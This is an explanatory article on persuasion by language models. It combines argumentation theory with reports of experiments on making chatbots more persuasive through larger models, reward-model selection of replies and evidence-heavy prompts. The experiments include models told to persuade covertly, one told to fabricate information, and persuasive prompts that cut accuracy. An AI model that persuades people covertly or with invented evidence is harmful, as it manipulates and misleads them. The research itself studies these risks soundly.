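# Persuasive Argumentation by Generative AI and Its Demonstrated Weaknesses

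## What it means to persuade and what it means to argue well

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to a request. They can write an argument for nearly any position within seconds and defend it in conversation for as long as the other person keeps replying. Psychologists and political scientists study how these arguments affect readers, while scholars of argumentation, a field that draws on philosophy, linguistics and computer science, study whether the reasons given are good.

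Experimenters usually measure persuasion by giving some people a persuasive message and others an unrelated message or none, then asking them all how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between the groups, in percentage points, is called the persuasive effect. Because this measurement doesn't assess the reasons given, a bad argument can have a large effect and a good one can have none. Judging the reasons requires a separate vocabulary, most of which is much older than computers.

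### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A paragraph takes a hundred or more of these steps. The probabilities come from training. A developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly by human writers, and after each prediction adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

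After this stage, a model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers address this with post-training, in which they train the model further on examples of good replies, then score its own replies and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The same base model can become a cautious assistant or a pushy salesman, depending on which replies score highly. The prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, including the instructions, the question and the conversation so far. It changes which continuations are likely without changing the model's internal numbers. For example, a model instructed to win over a sceptical farmer will probably write a different kind of paragraph from one instructed to brief a minister.

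Human writing is full of arguments, and they follow familiar patterns. A claim follows "experts agree that", a comparison follows "just as", and a warning follows "if we allow this". A model that predicts such text well has to reproduce these patterns, but that doesn't guarantee that its premises are true. The true sentence is often also the likely one, and post-training can strengthen this tendency, especially where a developer can check answers automatically, as in arithmetic or programming. But a precise figure with a respectable source can be a likely continuation even when no such figure exists, and nobody has an automatic check for whether three reasons together justify closing a road to cars.

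There is also no guarantee that a language model's conclusions follow from its premises. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses Haas and colleagues' term "facsimile problem" to describe how a model's design does not guarantee that the process behind a moral judgement resembles the reasoning shown in the text. The point seems to hold for arguments generally. A "therefore" in the output shows only that the word was likely at that point, so readers have to examine the inference itself. It may well hold, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on what produced it. Checking a text therefore involves checking its reasoning as well as its facts. *Experimenting with ChatGPT in the Teaching of Argumentative Writing* (Rocci and D'Agostino) adopts the term "reason checking" from Visser, Lawrence and Reed, who called for a move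 from fact checking to reason checking.

### Premises, conclusions and schemes

The philosopher Trudy Govier defines an argument as a set of claims in which someone offers one or more, the premises, as reasons for another, the conclusion. Allen (2013), in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, treats this as a version of the standard textbook definition. Real arguments seldom state all of their premises and conclusions, so much of argument analysis consists of writing down the missing ones. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, give an example from a BBC page that states two premises: everyone, including murderers, has a right to life, and executing a person violates that right. The example leaves unstated the conclusion, that the death penalty is wrong, and a third premise, that no purpose of the state could outweigh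 the right to life.

The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career cataloguing argument schemes, the recurrent patterns of everyday reasoning. Catalogues list several dozen of them. In argument from expert opinion, a claim is plausible because an expert in the field asserts it. In argument from consequences, one should adopt or reject a policy because it would lead to something good or bad. In practical reasoning, as Walton (2012) describes it in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, one should take an action because it would help to reach one's goal.

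The premises of these arguments make the conclusion plausible for the time being. Logicians call such arguments defeasible because new information can defeat the conclusion even if every premise stays true. *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) quotes Walton's view that someone who accepts the premises has a good reason to accept the conclusion too, but should not accept it "uncritically". Each scheme therefore has its own set of critical questions, which mark the places where an argument of that pattern can fail.

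Appeals to expert opinion show how this works. According to Spangler's *Review of Govier*, Govier's textbook allows an appeal to authority only on certain conditions, which are easily turned into questions. Does the claim fall within a recognised body of knowledge? Is the person an expert in it, and do the other experts agree? Does the person have a vested interest in the claim, or a record of dishonesty about such matters? A reader can ask these questions about any sentence that begins "a leading economist says" without holding a view on economics. That is a large part of the method's appeal for people who assess arguments on contested subjects, because the arguer's choice of scheme determines which objections the arguer must be able to answer, and the assessor's politics need not affect the judgment. Analysts of longer texts often follow a fixed sequence of checks, such as the procedure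 called CAPNA.

A fallacy is an argument that looks acceptable but breaks a rule of good reasoning or fair discussion. Many fallacies misuse ordinary argument schemes. For example, citing a cardiologist on heart disease is sensible, but citing the same cardiologist on pension reform is a fallacious appeal to authority. The two arguments may have the same form, so searching for suspicious wording will not distinguish them. This is why critical questions are useful for finding fallacies.

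### Three standards of quality

In 1958, Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca asked whether a strong argument is one "which gains the adherence of the audience" or one "which ought to gain it". Wachsmuth and colleagues, who cite the question, found no settled meaning for "strength" and dropped the term. After surveying theories from Aristotle onward, they replaced it with three standards. Cogency is the logical quality of a single argument. Effectiveness is rhetorical quality, or how well argumentation persuades an audience of the author's position or reinforces their agreement with it. Reasonableness is dialectical quality, or how much a piece of argumentation helps resolve the disagreement. The three standards are divided into eleven components, and together with an overall score they form a taxonomy of fifteen dimensions.

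| Standard | Component | A text meets it when |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | a premise is rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | a premise counts for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | the premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | the presentation makes the author worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | it creates emotions that open the audience to the arguments |
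| | Clarity | the language is correct, largely unambiguous and free of needless complexity or digression |
| | Appropriateness | the style suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| | Arrangement | issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | the audience accepts both the choice of arguments and the manner of stating them |
| | Global relevance | it helps the parties toward an ultimate conclusion |
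| | Global sufficiency | it rebuts the objections that the author could have anticipated |

The standards for persuading and for arguing well overlap by design. Good reasons are one means of persuading people, as Aristotle held, so a cogent argument is more likely to be effective. Appeals to emotion can also be part of a good argument. An appeal to pity may be proportionate in a speech about famine, but it becomes a fault when it takes the place of a reason. The taxonomy is still in use, for instance in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026).

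### Govier's conditions and their order

Govier uses the mnemonic ARG for the three conditions of a cogent argument: its premises must be acceptable, be relevant to the conclusion, and together give adequate grounds for it. She based them on earlier work by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who paired each condition with a family of fallacies. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the families as problematic premise, irrelevant reason and hasty conclusion.

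Govier deliberately chose the word "acceptable", which is weaker than "true", to describe what premises must be. In a note that Spangler quotes, she argues that truth is neither sufficient nor necessary. A premise may be true, but if neither speaker nor audience has any way of knowing that, it is no use in an argument between them. An argument may also usefully start from an assumption that the speaker thinks false, in order to show where it leads. Still, a premise is not acceptable just because someone happens to accept it. Under Govier's conditions, which Allen reproduces, a premise is acceptable if, among other things, it is common knowledge, or if suitable testimony, a genuine authority or a further cogent argument supports it. It is unacceptable if common knowledge refutes it, if it contradicts another premise, if it is too vague to test, or if only a person who already believed the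 conclusion would grant it.

Allen thinks that Govier dropped the truth requirement too quickly. A theory could require that a good argument have true premises and, separately, that an audience have good reason to believe them before the argument counts as good for that audience. The dispute matters in practice for machine-written text. An argument that rests on an invented statistic with a convincing attribution immediately fails the standard of truth. To apply the standard of acceptability, the assessor must ask what the reader had reason to believe about the source, and a reader who cannot look it up may find that hard to answer.

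A premise is relevant, in Govier's sense, if its truth would count in favour of the conclusion. Premises give adequate grounds if, taken together, they support the conclusion strongly enough. Irrelevant premises cannot give adequate grounds, so an argument that fails on relevance also fails on grounds. Relevant premises can still be too weak, so an argument can fail on grounds alone. Acceptability is independent of both conditions and can fail by itself.

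Any argument with adequate grounds also meets the relevance condition, which makes the condition redundant for successful arguments. Vorobej (2008), in *Cogency, Compactness and Microstructure*, accepts this but keeps the condition for arguments that fail. An argument that appeals to irrelevant information needs a different premise, while one with too little relevant information needs more evidence of the kind it already has, even though both lack adequate grounds.

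In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair himself holds that the conditions keep a place in the evaluation of arguments only in "much-modified roles". Other accounts start from the purpose of arguing. In *The Epistemic, Epistemological Theory of Argument*, Lumer (2026) holds that the standard aim is to lead someone to a justified belief. On that view, a speech that persuades its audience with bad reasons fails to achieve the aim.

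Even an argument that meets all three conditions can have a false conclusion. Govier (1997) points out in *Arguing Forever?* that acceptable premises sometimes turn out false and that good grounds need not entail the conclusion. Two people can thus have cogent arguments for opposite conclusions. For such reasons, Johnson called for a second tier of appraisal, which requires an arguer to deal with objections and rival positions. Govier agrees with most of this but argues that no one can answer every objection, so arguers need a principle for deciding which ones deserve a reply. Wachsmuth and colleagues limit these to objections the author could have anticipated.

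### Argument as a discussion with rules

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics in Amsterdam as a theory of argumentation centred on the exchange of objections. Its model is the critical discussion, in which two parties try to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits. Van Eemeren and Garssen (2023), in *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited*, describe four stages. In the confrontation stage, the difference becomes clear. In the opening stage, the parties agree on a starting point. In the argumentation stage, they defend their positions against doubt and criticism, and in the concluding stage they determine how far the defence has succeeded.

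Ten rules govern the stages, and a fallacy is any move that breaks one. Neither party may prevent the other from advancing a standpoint or doubting one (rule 1). Whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request (rule 2), and may not present a premise as common ground when it is not (rule 6). The other rules cover matters such as misrepresentation of the other side, irrelevant argumentation, misuse of argument schemes and unclear language. These rules separate some fallacies that are traditionally grouped together, including two that textbooks both call an appeal to authority. A speaker who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" evades the duty to defend the claim by offering a personal guarantee. A speaker who cites an authority from the wrong field does attempt a defence, but misapplies an argument scheme.

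A speaker who asserts or concedes a proposition in a discussion also takes on a commitment to defend it or withdraw it. Walton and the logician Erik Krabbe thought a speaker could ruin a dialogue by never committing to anything or by never retracting anything. Formal persuasion dialogues turn such rules into a game that a judge can score.

In Van Eemeren and Garssen's account, people who argue want to win as well as to be reasonable, and each move they make serves both aims. They call balancing these aims strategic manoeuvring. A fallacy is a manoeuvre that has derailed because the wish to win has overridden a rule.

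### One analogy, taken apart

Suppose that a speaker at a parents' evening says this:

> Every coach knows that a muscle grows only when it has to work harder than before. A child's mind is no different. If we want stronger minds, this school should double its homework.

In Walton's basic scheme for argument from analogy, one case is generally similar to another, and a proposition is true in the first case, so it is true in the second. Here the first case, the source, is a muscle in training, and the second, the target, is a child's mind at school. The speaker applies to the mind the proposition that more work makes a muscle stronger. The speaker then uses practical reasoning to conclude that the school should set more homework, since stronger minds are the goal and homework is the means.

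One of the three critical questions Walton attaches to the scheme concerns differences between the cases that weaken the similarity. An obvious difference here is that a muscle responds to load more or less whatever its source, so a sack of sand works as well as a barbell, while what a child learns depends on what is in the exercise. Forty more sums of a type the child has already mastered may teach nothing.

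The proposition does not quite hold even in the source case. The speaker said that a muscle grows *only* when it works harder, which makes harder work necessary for growth, but the argument needs it to be sufficient. Muscles also need rest, and lifters who double the weight overnight risk injury. If anything, the source case, correctly described, supports a modest increase with time to recover.

The third question is whether some other case resembles the source but calls for a different conclusion. A singer's voice, for example, is part of the body and improves with training, but singing teachers warn pupils against suddenly doubling their practice hours. Walton calls this kind of reply a counter-analogy. Even if the analogy held up under all three questions, the practical reasoning would still have gaps, because "harder" does not mean "twice as much" and homework is only one way to make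 children think harder.

The argument meets Govier's conditions only in part. The remark about muscles, as worded, is acceptable as common knowledge, but the claim that the mind is "no different" is not, because anyone can name a difference. The comparison is weakly relevant, since minds and muscles both improve with some kinds of practice, but it gives far too little support for doubling homework. If the speaker had added that opponents of homework were lazy at school themselves, that premise would have been irrelevant, and more detail about their schooldays would not have made it relevant.

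The speech is rather good rhetoric. It is short, clear and well ordered, it draws on the credibility of coaches, and it gives parents an image they can repeat at home. Listeners at a meeting have no time to work through critical questions. Whether the speech would change their minds is still an empirical question, and parents who fight over homework every night might not be persuaded.

The argument does badly as a contribution to a discussion. The speaker has no answer to the most predictable objection, that the children are already tired. By saying "A child's mind is no different", the speaker presents the disputed point as something everyone accepts, which breaks rule 6. If a parent asked for evidence that more homework produces more learning, replying "ask any coach" would evade the duty to defend. How much this matters depends on the occasion. The same three sentences would be harmless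 enough as encouragement to a pupil before an exam. Walton and Hyra (2018) argue in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts* that nobody can evaluate an analogy without considering the dialogue it belongs to.

Suppose a second speaker reports that two of the school's four maths classes had an extra half hour of practice each week last year. The speaker says that the classes started level and that these two had gained somewhat more by spring, and suggests that the school might therefore extend the practice for one term and test again. This argument is better on cogency and probably on reasonableness. It is also much duller, and it would not be surprising if the muscle argument persuaded more of the audience.

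### Whether persuasion tracks quality

Research on people arguing with people gives some reason to expect persuading and arguing well to go together. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three raters score 304 argumentative texts from debate websites, all written before machine-written arguments became common. The ratings for cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person gave both scores to each text, so a general liking for a text could raise both. The effectiveness scores also recorded how persuasive the raters thought a text was, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Most of the texts handled objections poorly, which matters for any comparison with machines. By majority verdict, 231 of the 304 earned the lowest score for answering the objections an author could foresee, and only one earned the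 highest.

People can recognise a fallacy as unreasonable when it is plain enough. In a research project that ran from 1996 to 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Bert Meuffels asked respondents to rate short dialogues for reasonableness on a seven-point scale. All 24 types of fallacy scored below the midpoint except *tu quoque*, the reply that the critic does the same thing. Respondents generally found the matching dialogues without a fallacy reasonable. But the researchers had used clear-cut examples and kept loaded content out of them. Fallacies are harder to see in everyday argument, and van Eemeren and Garssen now treat hidden fallacies as a way for arguers to make their case more effective.

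Listeners may also fail to think of objections themselves. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn, whose work Govier discusses, interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about open questions such as the causes of unemployment. Half could not state a single objection to their own view. People who cannot think of objections to a belief they have held for years may also be unable to think of any to a fluent paragraph they have just read.

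If arguments persuade because they are cogent, then a model that persuades more people will tend to reason better, and its success is mostly good news. But if clarity, apparent expertise and the amount of detail can persuade people without cogency, its success is little evidence of how good its reasons are. Studies of machine-written arguments therefore need to test whether persuasive success tracks the quality of the argument and, when it does not, whether audiences can tell the difference.

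## Experiments on training and prompting models to persuade

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested four ways to make a model more persuasive: choosing a larger model, training it further, changing its instructions and telling it about the people it will talk to. They ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 claims that the models made.

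### How the experiments worked

The participants were UK adults who take part in online studies for pay. Each read a policy statement, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They rated on scales from 0 to 100 how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second rating and combined the three into one attitude score. Participants then explained their view in writing and chatted with a model by text for two to ten turns. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them to agree with the statement without revealing that aim. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or working from home. Afterwards everyone gave the same three ratings again.

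The researchers adjusted for people's starting attitudes when calculating the persuasive effect. Software assigned the issue, the model, the training method and the prompt at random, so differences between conditions should not reflect differences in who took part. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after assignment, somewhat unevenly, but the main results held when the researchers assumed these people had not changed their minds.

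Conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further than a 200-word message from the same model did. When the researchers followed up with participants in the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained, which politeness towards the experimenters would not easily explain.

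### Larger models and further training

On average, a tenfold increase in training computation, a common measure of model size, was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved people by about 1 point, while Llama-3.1-405B, the largest that the researchers could train themselves, moved them by almost 9. The relationship was clearest among models that the researchers had given the same conversational training. Among commercial models, whose developers do their own post-training, size made no reliable difference.

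In the third experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.76. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training because they believe the two versions are the same size. That inference is reasonable, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about either version for outsiders to confirm it.

The researchers then tried their own persuasion training on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. One method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. To find good examples, the researchers predicted each earlier participant's final attitude from their starting attitude, their issue and their personal characteristics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had ended furthest above the prediction, and trained the models on about 9,000 of them.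 The gain was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps many of those conversations had succeeded because of the participant or luck, which would leave the models little to learn from the wording.

The other method left the persuading model unchanged and used a second model, called a reward model, to score its replies. The researchers cut off 56,283 earlier conversations at various points and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. During a live chat, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies to every message, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. The method added 2.32 points to the effect of the Llama models, but only 0.63 points to that of commercial models. The researchers suggest that commercial models may produce more similar candidates, which leaves less to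 choose from.

With a reward model, the smaller Llama was slightly more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". However, the reward model that picked the small Llama's replies was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Fine-tuning alone raised the small Llama's persuasive effect only from 5.93 to 6.72 points. A campaigner with only a laptop would need a much smaller reward model, which the study did not test.

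### Prompts and personal details

In most conditions, each persuading model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt contained only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt contained instructions to lead with evidence, cite specific studies and expert opinions, and focus on facts that the user was unlikely to know. It was the most effective, at 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. A prompt that described several strategies and let the model choose among them was 1.37 points more effective than the basic prompt, and a prompt to argue like a professional debater was 1.26 points more effective.

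The more psychological strategies did worse. Storytelling and appeals to social norms made no difference on average. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, reduced persuasion by 0.78 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's views before offering reasons, reduced it by 1.53 points. Human canvassers have changed minds with deep canvassing, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results apply only to these strategies as models carry them out.

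Using personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 points on average and by less than one point with every method. The researchers put a participant's initial attitude and reasons into the prompt, or used such details, along with age, politics and other characteristics, in fine-tuning or in the reward model. Some earlier experiments, including one with GPT-4, had suggested a larger effect.

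| Change | Effect before, in points | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation (projected) | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 8.62 | 3.14 | 36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, both Llama models | 7.3 | 0.26 | 4% |
| Reward model, both Llama models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model, smaller Llama only | 5.93 | 3.04 | 51% |
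| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.34 | 2.26 | 27% |
| Personal details | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

The study's abstract reports gains of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting. The first figure matches the smaller Llama with a reward model, whose effect rose by 3.04 points, from 5.93 to 8.97. The second matches the information prompt, which added 2.26 points to a starting effect of 8.34. The post-training gain is only about a third larger than the prompting gain in points, but almost twice as large in percentages. The same gain in points is a larger percentage when the starting effect is small. If a reward model had added 3.04 points to GPT-4.5, which started at about 10.5, the gain would have been 29%. The 51% is also the best case, and a developer who applied the same method to a commercial model could expect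 far less.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues think models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. To test this, they measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "Crime fell by a tenth in the first year" counts as a claim even if it is false, but "we owe it to our children" doesn't count because it can't be fact-checked. GPT-4o extracted the claims from every message. For a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at .87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers.

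The prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more people, as the results of the third experiment show.

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the basic prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Choice of strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
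| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |

Across all the experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The correlation across prompts was .77, but with only eight prompts, anything from .09 to .99 is compatible with the data. In a separate analysis of all the conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and for 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between condition averages, so they do little to explain why one participant changed their mind and another did not.

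The researchers also repeated the analysis with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned, because a count of claims might partly reflect writing style. They found much the same pattern. This supports the result, although people who have just changed their minds may be inclined to report that they learned something.

The number of claims does not explain every result, so what the claims are and how the model uses them must matter too. The norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. It told the model to show that other people supported the policy, and a policy's popularity is often a weak argument for it. Under the information prompt, xAI's Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved them by 15.5.

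Counting claims also misses most of what makes an argument cogent, because it doesn't measure whether the claims are relevant or give adequate grounds for the conclusion. A model could score highly by listing twenty true but irrelevant statistics.

### The cost in accuracy

To check the claims, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. The scores correlated at .84 with those of the two professional fact-checkers. All the messages in that comparison came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the checker's performance on the output of other models is less certain.

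By this measure, 81% of all claims were accurate. But the information prompt, which persuaded best, also made models less accurate. In the third experiment, accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 78% under the other prompts and 62% under the information prompt. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 and from 73% to 45% for Grok-3. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost only about 5 percentage points, from 90% to 84%, but the prompt also increased its persuasiveness less than GPT-4.5's.

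In the training experiments, greater persuasiveness similarly came with lower accuracy. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and barely changed their persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

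Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose settings had the largest predicted effect. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and the checker rated 30% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, models made 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16% were rated inaccurate.

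Still, among the models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy therefore depends on how a model is made persuasive.

The accuracy scores also vary for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. GPT-4.5 scored 70% in the second experiment and 81% in the third, although both used the same set of issues and neither used a reward model. The older GPT-4o also scored about 9 percentage points higher in the third experiment. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one experiment than between experiments.

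### Whether the claims do the persuading

Because the researchers assigned prompts at random, it is fairly safe to conclude that the information prompt made models more persuasive, increased the number of claims and lowered accuracy. It is less certain that the extra claims caused the extra persuasion, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims. The prompt also told the model to use analogies, address common misconceptions and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Some of these instructions could improve the arguments by the standards of argumentation theory, which values answers to foreseeable objections. The prompt may have worked partly through better reasoning and partly through the number of claims, and the design cannot separate the two.

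Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the claim-density explanation more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They limited some of the models to replies of about 50 words at human writing speed, and the models' effect fell by 4.2 points. The drop is consistent with the explanation, but the limit changed the length and pace of the conversation as well as the amount of information.

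A model might persuade better if it can invent whatever evidence it needs. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than under the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups of participants read almost equally accurate messages.

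A comparison across conditions is more informative. The researchers estimated how a condition's average effect varied with its total number of claims and its number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01 more. The other experiments gave different figures, but inaccurate claims did not add persuasion in any of them once the total number of claims was held constant. This is a correlation, and conditions with many false claims may have had other faults, but it suggests that the false claims were a by-product. When a prompt demands specific and unfamiliar evidence, a model can run out of facts it has reliably learned and invent plausible studies or percentages instead.

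### Newer models and longer campaigns

If falsehoods are a by-product, a better-informed model should be able to persuade without them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides some evidence that this has happened. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked with GPT-5.6 about 60 of the issues from the *Science* study, with the same information prompt. Among participants who received no warning about the chatbot, support for the policy they discussed rose by 12.6 points. Across the whole experiment, the same checking procedure rated 95.7% of the model's claims accurate.

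The 12.6-point change is not directly comparable with the earlier effects. It was measured from before the conversation to after it, without a control group that discussed something else, and the researchers deliberately chose issues on which people had proved persuadable. The accuracy figure is more impressive. The checking models were the same as in 2025, but they searched the web as it stood in August 2026, which may have changed some verdicts.

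Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also report that GPT-5.6 made 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in the *Science* study, and suggest that newer models may offer more information without the same loss of accuracy. But they compare GPT-5.6 with the average over all the earlier conditions, including prompts such as deep canvassing that produced few claims. The closest comparison is the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the information prompt, which made about 28 claims per conversation. GPT-5.6 made 12,681 claims in 1,500 conversations, or about 8.5 in each. Its conversations were shorter, with about four replies each, so it made about two claims per reply. GPT-4o made about four, if its conversations ran to the study's average of seven turns. So GPT-5.6 probably made fewer claims per reply, which may explain some of its accuracy. It can't explain all of it, because the August 2024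 version of GPT-4o made only about 11 claims per conversation under the same prompt, and just 84% of them were accurate.

The same experiment also shows that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims, because much the same information persuaded people far less when they had a reason to question it. Some participants saw a notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to conceal this, along with the beginning of those instructions. Their attitudes moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as those of participants who saw no notice. The chatbot had no information about who had seen the notice. It made about two claims per message in both groups, and 95% of the claims were accurate in one group and 96% in the other. Participants who knew the chatbot's purpose reported looking harder for flaws and arguing back more in their heads. Telling participants only that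 the chatbot was an AI made no measurable difference, probably because nearly all of them had already realised this.

All of these participants were paid and had agreed to read and reply for at least two turns. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether people would sit through long conversations full of facts without being paid. A field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that even two months of covert persuasion changed political views little. An effect of 10 or 15 points after a nine-minute chat is therefore a poor guide to what a real campaign would achieve, though it is still a fair way to compare models or prompts.

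## Experiments comparing models with human persuaders

Early studies suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared the two directly. Models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% CI −0.05 to 0.09).

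The studies disagreed a good deal, though, and the researchers estimated that about three-quarters of the variation among the twelve results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The oldest models were versions of GPT-3 and the newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five results came from single messages of under 200 words and five from live conversations. Two results recorded only how persuasive readers thought a message was. One of the seven studies, now titled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), had already found that a model persuaded quiz-takers more effectively than people who were paid to persuade them.

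Hölbling and colleagues included model, format and topic in one analysis. It found that models did better against humans in conversations than in single messages, which is plausible, but it also implausibly ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4. Both findings deserve little trust because the analysis estimated five coefficients from only twelve results, and the researchers warn of overfitting.

### GPT-4 in short debates

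Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. The debates covered 30 propositions, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. Software assigned the sides at random, so some people defended a view they did not hold. Each side had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

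GPT-4 with these personal details was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear winner (confidence interval 56% to 72%). These percentages are converted from odds. The odds of a participant ending up closer to the opponent's view were 1.812 times as high against this version of GPT-4 as against a human without the details, and 1.812 divided by 2.812 is 0.644. Without personal details, GPT-4's lead was too small to distinguish from zero. Human debaters who had the details did no better than those who did not, perhaps because they had to read and use them in limited time.

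Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 with personal details also beat GPT-4 without them, but that result depended on a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changes the p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat human debaters, but not that the details were the reason. The later experiments in *Science*, in which personal details added very little, suggest that they probably weren't the main reason.

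The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more. When GPT-4 had no personal details about its opponents, it therefore roughly matched untrained people while using fewer words. The experiment could not show whether it would have beaten them by writing more.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Salvi and colleagues suggested that future comparisons should include people with experience of competitive debating or political campaigns. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited both kinds of expert for *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They released the study in June 2026 and have since revised and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers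 preregistered all four, recording their designs and planned analyses before collecting data.

The first three experiments measured attitudes much as the 2025 study did, this time on ten UK policy statements, such as that the UK should abolish the two-child benefit cap even if welfare spending rises. The main change was that software connected some participants to a human persuader instead of a model. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and all received the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study.

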